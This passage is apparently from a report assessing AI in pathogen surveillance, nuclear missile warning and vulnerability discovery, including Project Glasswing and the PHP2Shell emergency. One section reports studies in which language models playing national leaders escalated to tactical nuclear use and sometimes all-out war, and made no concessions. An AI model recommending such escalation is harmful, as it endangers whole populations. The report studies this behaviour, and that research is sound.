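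Better measurements could change this assessment. For the monitoring systems, the most useful measurement would be the share of real cases they detect. Health agencies could compare sequencing results with every confirmed measles case in the areas they monitor and count the cases that sequencing missed. To isolate what AI contributes, researchers could mix known positives, including harmless designed sequences, into the flagged reads and have models and human experts review the same set separately.

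Uplift trials need current models and many more participants, who should have some training. To reliably detect a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% success rate, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. DNA suppliers' screening also needs regular testing against new AI designs, since an update made in 2025 may not catch what a model produces in 2027.

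It is hardest to establish whether earlier warning leads to earlier action. In Wisconsin it did, for one case of a disease that has a vaccine and a well-rehearsed response. Biobot took less than 12 hours on average to report a worrying detection to a health agency, but officials then asked how far to trust a faint signal, what a positive result meant and how to explain the uncertainty to the public. Matus and Harrison concluded that the response now needs more investment than the technology does.

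A staggered rollout could fairly test whether AI monitoring helps. No government can afford to equip every city at once, so it could choose the order at random and compare cities that have the monitor with those still waiting. The trial would mainly measure when officials first acted and how many people fell ill, rather than when the alert came. Dangerous new pathogens are too rare for such a trial, but agencies could send realistic practice alerts and time the response. If earlier alerts do not lead cities to act earlier, extra money would do more good in the health department than in the sequencing laboratory.

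## Does AI make nuclear warning safer?

No warning system has ever been tested against a real nuclear missile attack, so the evidence comes from past false alarms, trials on ordinary launches, military documents and simulated crises. This evidence suggests that machine learning can help crews discard false missile tracks, although a false track caused only one of the four best-known false alarms. The larger dangers come from using AI to judge what a launch means, and from rivals reacting to what they think AI can do.

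### How a warning reaches the president

An American infrared satellite usually detects a large rocket within about a minute of launch. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, the data goes to a control station in Colorado, where crews and computers turn it into an event report, work out whether the missile threatens North America and alert several command centres. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on the continent, then assesses whether an attack is under way. If the threat looks serious, officers bring the president into a conference call.

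Ground radars detect a missile later, because it must first rise above their horizon. For a long-range missile from Russia, that takes roughly ten minutes. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and England then measure its position and speed, and computers estimate where it will land.

Dual phenomenology requires officers to wait until satellites and radar agree. The wait takes about a third of a 30-minute flight, but it protects against errors that affect only one of them. Sunlight can look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but it produces no radar echo. In 1960 a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, which has no rocket plume for a satellite to detect. A second satellite is a weaker check. It can expose glare visible from only one angle, but both satellites would detect the heat of a large explosion.

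Even when satellites and radars agree, they show only that a missile is flying, not why someone launched it. Their agreement also doesn't protect the computers and cables that carry the data afterwards. Coverage may have gaps too, because the instruction gives a sensor system its top rating once it covers 75% of the area it is supposed to watch. In some places, only one kind of sensor may be able to detect a missile.

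### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a large Soviet missile attack because a simulated attack, meant for testing, had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off while officers contacted the satellite and radar crews, who had detected no launches, and the alert ended within minutes. A machine-learning filter for missile tracks would have made no difference, since the false data did not come from a sensor. Software that merges many sources might have made things worse by treating the simulation, which was designed to resemble an attack, as further evidence of one.

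On 3 June 1980, warning displays again showed incoming missiles, and the number jumped from a few to thousands. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing zeros with 2s in messages reporting how many missiles were coming. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers grew suspicious because the numbers changed erratically and displays at different command posts disagreed. The sensors had again detected nothing. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests using AI to recognise faulty equipment from unusual patterns in sensor readings. Similar software might have caught the bad chip. But ordinary error-checking codes can also catch corrupted messages, and engineers can prove which errors those codes will detect.

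The best case for machine learning is the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, because sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, and ground radars later found no missiles. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that if he had passed the warning on, Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation.

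A classifier trained on many examples of reflected sunlight might have stopped that alarm before Petrov saw it. But the satellite system had been in service for only about a year, so few examples would have been available for training. The Soviet computer rated its warning as highly reliable, and Petrov overruled it partly because he distrusted the new system. He would have found it harder to overrule a modern program that gave the same false warning with the same reliability rating.

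On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the crews. President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase activated and consulted his commanders until it was clear that the rocket would land far from Russia. Historians disagree about how dangerous the episode was. Software could have matched the rocket to Norway's notice only if someone had entered the notice, which could also have been sent to the crews. An AI classifier might also have made the crews' mistake, because this rocket was larger than those Norway had launched before.

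Of the four alarms, only the one in 1983 began with a false track. Separate computers for testing, error checks on messages and reliable delivery of launch notices could have prevented the other three. But these famous cases are a small and unusual sample. Hayes cites figures from the late 1970s and early 1980s, when American officers held frequent conferences about possible threats but only six events led to the more serious threat assessment conference. Most false signals cause routine work, and by reducing that work, a good filter would leave crews less tired when something serious happened.

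The Soviet computer program VRYAN is a closer precedent for using AI to assess threats. Soviet officials used it to estimate the risk of an American first strike, but they fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. VRYAN may have made war more likely even if it calculated correctly from the data it was given.

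### What the Pentagon is building

The Space Force's machine-learning filter is meant to reduce errors like the one in 1983. In its trial, it could remove 80% of false tracks. It had a planned budget of $5.4 million, and the Space Force expected to accept it for operations by early 2025. Accounts differ on what happens to a doubtful track. Sodders describes a tool that reduces the number of false events operators see. A Northrop Grumman manager told C4ISRNET that the software would mark a doubtful track but still show it to an operator, who would decide.

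If the software hides a track from a real missile, the satellite crew may never know. Labeling the track as doubtful instead would let someone catch the mistake, but it would save the crew less work. A compromise would be to hide only the least plausible tracks and have a second crew regularly check a sample of them. In either design the software uses only satellite data, so radars can still provide independent confirmation.

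The Defense Innovation Unit's September 2026 request is much broader. It covers software that merges sensor data with intelligence reports within five seconds and sends scored alerts to analysts or automated workflows. The request does not mention nuclear warning, and Peck reports it as a missile-defence project. But missile defence and nuclear warning share satellites and radars, so the software's assessments could easily reach the officers who advise a president.

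Automated alerts are easier to justify for interceptors than for nuclear forces. A few seconds matter to a crew choosing which interceptor to fire, and firing one unnecessarily costs money and leaves fewer for the next attack. A few seconds matter much less in a nuclear decision, where saving even 30 seconds would give a president with ten minutes to decide only 5% more time.

Merging the sources can also hide whether they agree. Suppose the software reports a 97% chance of an attack. Infrared and radar data may both support that figure, or a very strong infrared signal may have outweighed a radar that detected nothing. Only the first case counts as confirmation under dual phenomenology, but the score is the same in both. The request calls for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which would solve the problem if officers had time to read it. A simpler solution would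 be to show the infrared and radar results separately beside the combined score.

The intelligence used in a warning system may also be wrong. Agahi points to the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets. It is not clear how much AI contributed to that error, but a program that combined new radar data with outdated intelligence could misjudge a missile launch in a similar way.

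### Warning practice in the United States and China

The American instruction relies on procedures as well as sensors. One office controls changes to the warning system, so that nobody alters one part without considering the others. In the regional warning network, an operator must take two separate actions to send a missile report, which prevents accidental releases. But a site commander can drop the second action in a crisis or war, so this safeguard may be missing when a false report would do the most harm.

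China may have fewer such safeguards. The Pentagon believes that China's satellites and radars could detect an attack early enough for China to launch its missiles before the first warhead lands. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, judge that it probably does not require two kinds of sensor to agree. Their article, published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that China prefers technical remedies for false alarms because political or regulatory ones would slow its response.

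They find that Chinese military researchers are comparing successive radar scans, studying what fools infrared satellites, and using machine learning to merge data from many sensors. They also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the Chinese writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing an attack. More recently, a director at a missile-force research academy won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

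This evidence is indirect, because journals show what researchers study and the rules that warning crews follow are secret. Richter and Tom acknowledge that they cannot be highly confident. A Chinese analyst who read only the Defense Innovation Unit's request might conclude that the United States was also replacing dual phenomenology with merged data. Some Chinese writers worry about false alarms. In 2021 an article in the Chinese military's newspaper used the alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. The American evidence has weaknesses too, since the instruction dates from 2011 and parts of the public version are blacked out.

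If Richter and Tom are right, the same software could have opposite effects in the two countries. In the United States, a better filter would let fewer false signals reach an existing check. In China, merged data might replace that check. A program that removed 80% of false infrared signals would be a useful addition to a radar rule that stopped 99% of them, but a poor substitute for it.

Neither country can easily apply dual phenomenology to cruise missiles, which give off much less heat than ballistic missiles and do not follow a predictable arc. Hayes doubts that the American system can give early warning of cruise missiles or drones. AI might pick out their faint signals, but crews would often have data from only one kind of sensor. Many of these weapons can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and better detection would not reveal which kind was on board.

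### How AI could make a crisis more dangerous

Better warning gives leaders more time to decide only if the armed forces don't use up the time it saves. If a program recognises an attack two minutes sooner and commanders then plan to launch two minutes sooner, the president or party leader has no more time to think than before. Richter and Tom's evidence that China values a quick response makes this a serious possibility there. Automation can also act too fast for people to correct its mistakes. Schwartz and Horowitz give the example of the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. The market recovered, but a country could not recover from a nuclear exchange in the same way.

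#### Fabricated evidence

Fake news has already provoked a nuclear threat. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too, after reading an invented story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Writing that story did not require AI, but AI now makes it much easier to produce convincing video or audio of a leader ordering an attack.

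A fake video can change how people interpret a sensor alarm, even though it cannot create a rocket plume or a radar echo. Petrov doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles, but he might have judged the 1983 alarm differently if a convincing fake recording of the American president announcing a limited strike had appeared an hour earlier. A fake could also raise the confidence score of a missile alert if the warning software analyzes video and intelligence reports along with radar data. Keeping the sensor assessment separate from the political assessment would limit the damage.

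AI can also help expose fakes, as McGuire argues, but a president may have to decide before analysts finish checking. Calling the other government could be quicker. A call would help less if an intruder had planted false data in the warning system itself, because officers might trust their own screens over a rival's denial. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many players who could exploit a flaw in an opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this ability also launched a nuclear attack.

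#### Fear of losing hidden forces

Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles, according to a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Stanciuc (2026) reported the review's findings in November in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. The studies do not prove that American AI can find the missiles, and they may not reflect the views of China's leaders. Researchers also have an interest in stressing threats that justify their own projects. But even if the fear is mistaken, it can make a false alarm more dangerous.

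Consider a leader who has received a warning. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, *M* the harm of launching by mistake, and *L* the harm of waiting if the attack is real, all in the leader's own judgement. Launching at once looks better than waiting when:

*p* > *M* / (*M* + *L*)

If the leader's missiles are well hidden, waiting does little harm. Suppose a mistaken launch would be 99 times as bad as waiting through a real attack. The leader would then launch only if at least 99% sure that the attack was real. But suppose the leader thinks a rival has used AI to locate most of the missiles, so that a mistaken launch seems only three times as bad. The leader would then launch if at least 75% sure. Better tracking by one country can therefore make the other more likely to act on a false alarm, even if neither has changed its warning software.

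A leader who shared this fear could respond in safer ways, such as building more submarines or moving missiles more often. But these measures take years and a lot of money, while a leader can adopt launch on warning as soon as the sensors work.

#### The bargaining value of automated threats

A government might automate its nuclear forces to frighten its opponents. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are hard to make convincing because carrying them out would invite retaliation. A leader who hands the decision to a computer may seem less able to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car.

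They tested the idea on 800 members of the British public in 2023, about 1,060 more in 2024, and 117 British members of parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and had threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In one version, Russia's president kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO attack.

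In the first public study, people who read about the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read about the threat under human control. About 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human-controlled one. They also thought an accidental launch was about 13 points more likely. The second study, which used less dramatic wording, again found that automation made the threat more believable, but found no statistically significant effect on willingness to defy it.

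Members of parliament put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automated threat. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), an article for a wider audience, says that automation made Russia's threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The claim about credibility fits the public much better than the politicians, whose views matter more in a crisis. Participants in the studies were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on, but a real government would have trouble proving this.

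The experiments suggest that leaders are modestly tempted to automate, even when they know it is dangerous. The Soviet "dead hand" left the launch to an officer in a bunker and acted only after sensors had detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had been lost. The system in the experiments would launch on a warning alone. If it mistook sunlight on clouds for a missile launch, it could start a nuclear war, with no one in Petrov's position to stop it.

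### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models in three scenarios, with ten games for each combination. In each game, copies of the same model controlled all eight countries. For 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack.

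GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose a nuclear action. Nuclear actions made up about 0.1% to 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7% of those chosen by a version of GPT-4 without safety training. All five models escalated to some degree, sometimes suddenly. These models are several generations old, so their rates are mainly of historical interest.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Nuclear weapons appeared far more often than in the earlier study. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached at least the level shown:

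| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. The opponent could not tell that this was an accident, much as a warning crew may detect a launch without knowing its cause. No model made a concession, even when losing.

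GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This is worrying because a real missile warning also comes with a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

A third study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested models on single decisions instead of whole games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences about the danger. They put each prompt to each of eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

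In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended actual use in less than 2% of its answers. The average share was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. This difference may not be bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

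Some of the gap between this benchmark and Payne's games comes from repetition. Over 16 turns, the approximate average length of Payne's games, a 2% chance of nuclear use per turn would become about a 28% chance of at least one use. That is still far below the 64% to 86% in the table. The rest may come from the different models, from playing against an opponent, or from instructions that made the game a contest to win. Neither study had people play the same scenarios, so the results do not show that the models are more aggressive than human leaders.

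The benchmark's most useful finding for warning systems may be how often the models' answers changed. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Anyone using a language model to draft options for a president would therefore need to run it many times and show how much the answers varied.

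These studies provide little evidence about software that sorts missile tracks, because a track filter doesn't compete against an opponent or choose between military actions, and engineers can count its errors on data from past launches. The simulations are relevant to language models that advise on a response and, to a lesser extent, to models that summarise intelligence or explain an alert. Reports on the Pentagon's AI projects often fail to distinguish these jobs, which makes it easy to cite frightening simulation results against a useful filter, or a filter's good results in support of an AI adviser.

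### What would settle the question

The Space Force could start by publishing how many real launches its filter has processed and how many it missed. If a filter misses none of *N* launches, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 3/*N*. To show that it misses fewer than 1 launch in 1,000, it would need to process about 3,000 without missing any. Sodders's figures imply only about five real events a month, so the test would take almost 50 years. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at the Colorado station, and at that rate the test would take about a year or less. The two counts probably measure different things, and outsiders cannot tell which one applies.

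Even a perfect score would be based on test flights, space launches and regional wars. A large nuclear attack might involve decoys, jamming and damaged satellites. Engineers can simulate these conditions, but they should report the results separately from those on real events, because a simulation includes only the tricks its designers thought of.

The armed forces could also test the crews and the software together. They could replay versions of the four historical false alarms, mixed with simulated attacks, and randomly assign crews to work with or without AI. In some runs, the software should give wrong assessments with high confidence. Crews with AI should recognise more of the false alarms than crews without it, miss no more of the attacks, and report early enough to give leaders more time. The software is not ready for nuclear warning if crews do well only when it is right.

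For China, Richter and Tom list signs that would change their minds: evidence that merged data only supports a decision and that officers still check each kind of sensor, separate AI assessments for infrared and radar, and more discussion of false alarms among political leaders. Outsiders may never see the first two. But the United States and China could describe their confirmation rules to each other without revealing how well their sensors work, and Hayes argues that nuclear-armed states should share such procedures. If each government knew that the other waited for confirmation from two independent sensors, it would have less reason to fear a launch caused by a software error.

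## Does finding software flaws first protect more than it exposes?

Defenders and attackers search for the same software vulnerabilities, so one capability helps both sides more directly in cyber defence than in any other field. Someone who knows about a software flaw needs only a computer to exploit it, whereas using a biology model's design requires a laboratory. Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI searches protect organisations that install fixes quickly and may leave others worse off. AI has made vulnerabilities much quicker to find, but people still do most of the checking, repairing and installing.

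The intrusion detectors that Axelsson analysed look for attacks that have already begun, while a vulnerability search looks for weaknesses before anyone attacks. Large programs contain plenty of weaknesses, and a tool that finds them helps an attacker far more than one that flags odd logins. The two kinds of tool can work together, since a network filter can block attacks on a flaw that nobody has repaired yet.

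### The life of a vulnerability

Most vulnerabilities begin as a programmer's mistake, which may go unnoticed for years. In the searches of open-source software that Anthropic (2026) tracks on a dashboard, a model first flags candidates, which are mistakes that may be real vulnerabilities. Someone then has to verify each candidate by reproducing the problem and judging how serious it is. Anthropic uses six outside security firms for this work.

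The finder then discloses the flaw privately to the maintainers, the people who look after the software, and gives them time to write a patch before publishing the details. The maintainers test the patch and release it, often with an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Then everyone who runs the software has to install the new version.

The patch gap is the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its repair on affected machines. Few people know about the flaw until the maintainers release a patch. Attackers can then compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reports that, with AI, most attackers can write a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw, in under an hour. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations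 typically take three months to patch exploited vulnerabilities, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026.

Faster discovery increases the number of known flaws waiting for repair, but it doesn't shorten the patch gap, which starts at discovery. If researchers report 20 flaws a day and each takes 100 days to repair, about 2,000 are waiting at any time. If they report 40 a day and repair times stay the same, about 4,000 are waiting. The flaws already existed, but now there are also written reports that someone could leak or steal.

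### What the searches of 2026 found

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), an article on a German website about AI, reports that VulnCheck, which sells data on software vulnerabilities, had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for the year by 13 November. Another tally stood at 97,664 the next morning. The total for 2025 was 48,150. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI searches. Some of the growth comes from changes in record-keeping, since more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of attacks on software.

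VulnCheck also finds that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, and that this share has stayed stable. Because the total has doubled, a stable share means twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400 in 2026 compared with 670 in 2025. These figures are rough. Zero Day Clock does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded, partly because of the change in numbering.

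Software companies that search their own products for flaws have had the best results. In October 2026, Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft had fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities that month, more than in any earlier full year, and had credited language models for the volume. In April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. These companies control most of the process because they can verify a flaw, write the patch and send it to users' machines automatically.

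#### Project Glasswing

Open-source software is harder to repair this way because the finder and the maintainer are usually strangers. Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give companies and open-source groups access to Mythos, so that they could find vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself, and this is the only part that outsiders can measure. Its dashboard gave these totals for 2 November:

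| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without outside review, so each row is not simply a subset of the one above. Only 1,862 reports came through the security firms, although the firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws. Some of the rest were duplicates or flaws that maintainers were unlikely to fix. But Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are waiting because nobody has had time to report them, and a list of those flaws would be very valuable to a thief.

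Patrick Garrity gives a harsher account in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the public register of its findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings to its total, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

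KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains why this number is so much lower than Anthropic's 629. Anthropic counts every reported flaw that maintainers have since patched, whether or not they replied to the report. Only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic's count is the better measure of repair, but even by that count, about seven in eight reported flaws have no patch. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck ends its article by advertising its own products.

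By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures quoted by Openwall (2026), a project that publishes security discussions. The patched share has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch has grown from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers fixed roughly three flaws a day over that period. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

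Some of these reports don't warrant a patch. The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only about a sixth of the total. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports through Anthropic's scanning service. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could track, the curl project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Years of scrutiny may have left few serious flaws in curl, so scans of other projects could give better results. Claude also appears to overrate severity. In VulnCheck's data, Claude classed 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers classed 51.3% that way.

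Garrity doubts that the flaws are much use to attackers. He traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two, or 0.45%. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported a similar rate for AI-found flaws in July. But with only two cases, the 95% range around Garrity's figure is wide, from about 0.05% to 1.6%, and includes the 1.4% average exploitation rate for all vulnerabilities. Attackers have also had only a few months to use these flaws, and a low rate may mean that defenders fixed the important ones in time.

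#### Why repair is slower

When Anthropic widened defenders' access to its models in October, experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* said that faster discovery helps but that repair remains the bottleneck. Models no longer limit discovery. On CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20% in early 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In the same announcement, Anthropic calls human checking the bottleneck. In response, it has offered free scans to maintainers who ask for them and sent almost 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that wanted everything in bulk. This warns maintainers sooner but shifts the checking to them, and they are often volunteers. Since late October, curl has accepted low-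 and medium-severity reports only in public because there are so many.

Checking flaws carefully before disclosing them seems to help get them fixed. KIberblick runs its own small AI search for flaws and has reported 120 in 15 projects. It verifies each flaw and supplies evidence that maintainers can reproduce, and it says they have fixed 80% of the flaws. A programme this small can choose easy projects and spend more time on each one, so Anthropic might not reach the same fix rate by copying the method.

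AI could also write the patches, but this was not yet reliable in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities, with varying instructions and amounts of help. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program does. Both models had low success rates. The models often closed some routes and missed others, or added checks that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake in place.

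Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and both developers have since released stronger models, but the result still matters for the patch gap. An incomplete patch is in one respect worse than a delayed one, because it shows attackers where the flaw is while users believe they are safe.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency patches for two vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server.

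The case began well before AI was involved. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which funds PHP's development, says that one of its programmers saw the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024, after an ordinary security audit. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it. Every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software, and the security team needed a consensus to choose one. Work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this delay a structural failure.

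On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif showed that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying mistake that day. The repair became the Foundation's top security priority and took 71 days, with staff eventually working on it around the clock.

Word leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned release. The Foundation published the patches early, while companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October. CrowdSec, a company whose customers share data on attacks, first blocked an attempt on the morning of the release. Its filter had been active for nearly four hours when the patches came out, so some websites had protection before they could install the patches.

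The mass break-ins that people feared did not happen in the first days. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted attempts from 1,187 internet addresses by 25 October, with a steady 130 or so new addresses a day. No public exploit worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes some successful attacks. By December, Irei was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the security industry had overreacted.

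The small number of break-ins doesn't settle that. Many sites escaped because their owners had installed the patch, filtered the traffic or gone offline. CrowdSec's data suggests that the difficulty of the attack also helped. A government that had known this on 20 October might have kept more websites running, but only by relying on attackers not to improve their exploits overnight.

AI searching clearly helped by demonstrating a danger that had been only a theoretical worry, which ended a long delay. It also exposed people to the leak. How far it raised the risk depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. Two teams reported it on the same day, which suggests that attackers might have found it too. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) covers the Foundation's explanation of the early signs and the later AI review. The Foundation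 had also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, yet it credits Calif, OpenAI and the security firm Wiz with revealing the flaw's full impact, so one scan by a strong model does not guarantee that the next team will find nothing.

### Attackers first, defenders later

Experts convened for the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) think AI will probably favour attackers in the near term. Attackers can use it to search for flaws, write exploits and deceive people with fewer steps and less skill. Defenders have to validate alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without interrupting important services, and AI speeds up this work less. The experts add that there is no widely accepted way to measure AI's cyber abilities, and their report, which was meant to inform decisions, makes no formal findings.

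Google's data fits this judgement. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that monthly disclosures roughly doubled between January and August, to 10,740. In those eight months, attackers exploited 141 of the newly disclosed vulnerabilities, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about two thirds higher. Google attributes the increase mainly to quick attacks on flaws that already had patches. An analyst quoted in Greig's *Google* (2026) suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to search for unknown flaws. If so, some of the extra attacks are a side effect of defenders' disclosures.

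Mozilla was more hopeful after its April fixes. It argued that a program contains a limited number of flaws, so a thorough enough search could find nearly all of them. Developers can search before release, and an attacker who finds no flaws has no way in. The National Academies' experts also think AI could eventually favour defenders. They imagine defenders continually searching, repairing and monitoring their systems. The better defenders know those systems, the greater their advantage would be, because attackers would struggle to gain the same knowledge from outside.

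This argument depends on how fast programmers add new flaws. Suppose a program gains *a* new flaws each year, and its developers find and repair a fraction *f* of all its flaws each year. The number of flaws will settle at *a*/*f*. With 100 new flaws a year and a repair rate of 20%, it settles at 500. Better AI might raise the repair rate to 60%, lowering the number to about 167. But if AI also doubles the amount of new code, and the new code is no safer than the old, the number settles at about 333, which leaves defenders better off than before but still with many flaws.

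The argument that finding flaws first protects more than it exposes is strongest for programs like Firefox, whose developers can search all the code and update nearly every copy. It is much weaker for a hospital that runs hundreds of programs from different suppliers, some of them now out of business. The National Academies' experts expect limits on access to advanced models to delay attackers for some time at best, because open models will spread. They put more weight on improving security generally.

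### Old software and few staff

An early find helps some organisations and harms others. Let *q* be the chance that attackers would find and use a flaw by themselves if no defender looked for it. Let *w* be the chance that they use it after defenders publish a patch, and *s* the share of machines that still lack the patch when they do. If an attack on a secret flaw would reach every machine, then finding and publishing the flaw reduces the expected number of victims when:

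*q* > *w* × *s*

For an ordinary flaw, *w* might be 1.4%, the average share of flaws that attackers exploit. If half of all machines lack the patch, publishing protects more than it exposes if attackers would otherwise have found and used more than 0.7% of such flaws. For a severe flaw that attackers are certain to use, the threshold rises to 50%. This simple calculation leaves out leaks and attacks before the patch is ready, both of which would weaken the case for publishing.

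An organisation that never installs patches has no such protection, because *s* is 1 for its machines. It benefits only if publishing a patch makes attackers less likely to use the flaw, but publishing usually makes them more likely to use it. When defenders search more, most of the benefit goes to organisations that update quickly, while much of the harm falls on those that don't.

Many organisations are in that position. Joviane Jardim, a researcher at the Swedish security firm Detectify, told Greig that only PHP versions 8.2 and newer receive patches, and that roughly half of all PHP websites run older ones. He expects that nobody is watching many of these sites. Some are old marketing pages, and others belong to devices with PHP built in. Their owners may not learn that a server exists until someone breaks into it. But Jardim thought an organisation with a complete list of its servers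 could finish the PHP repair in an afternoon.

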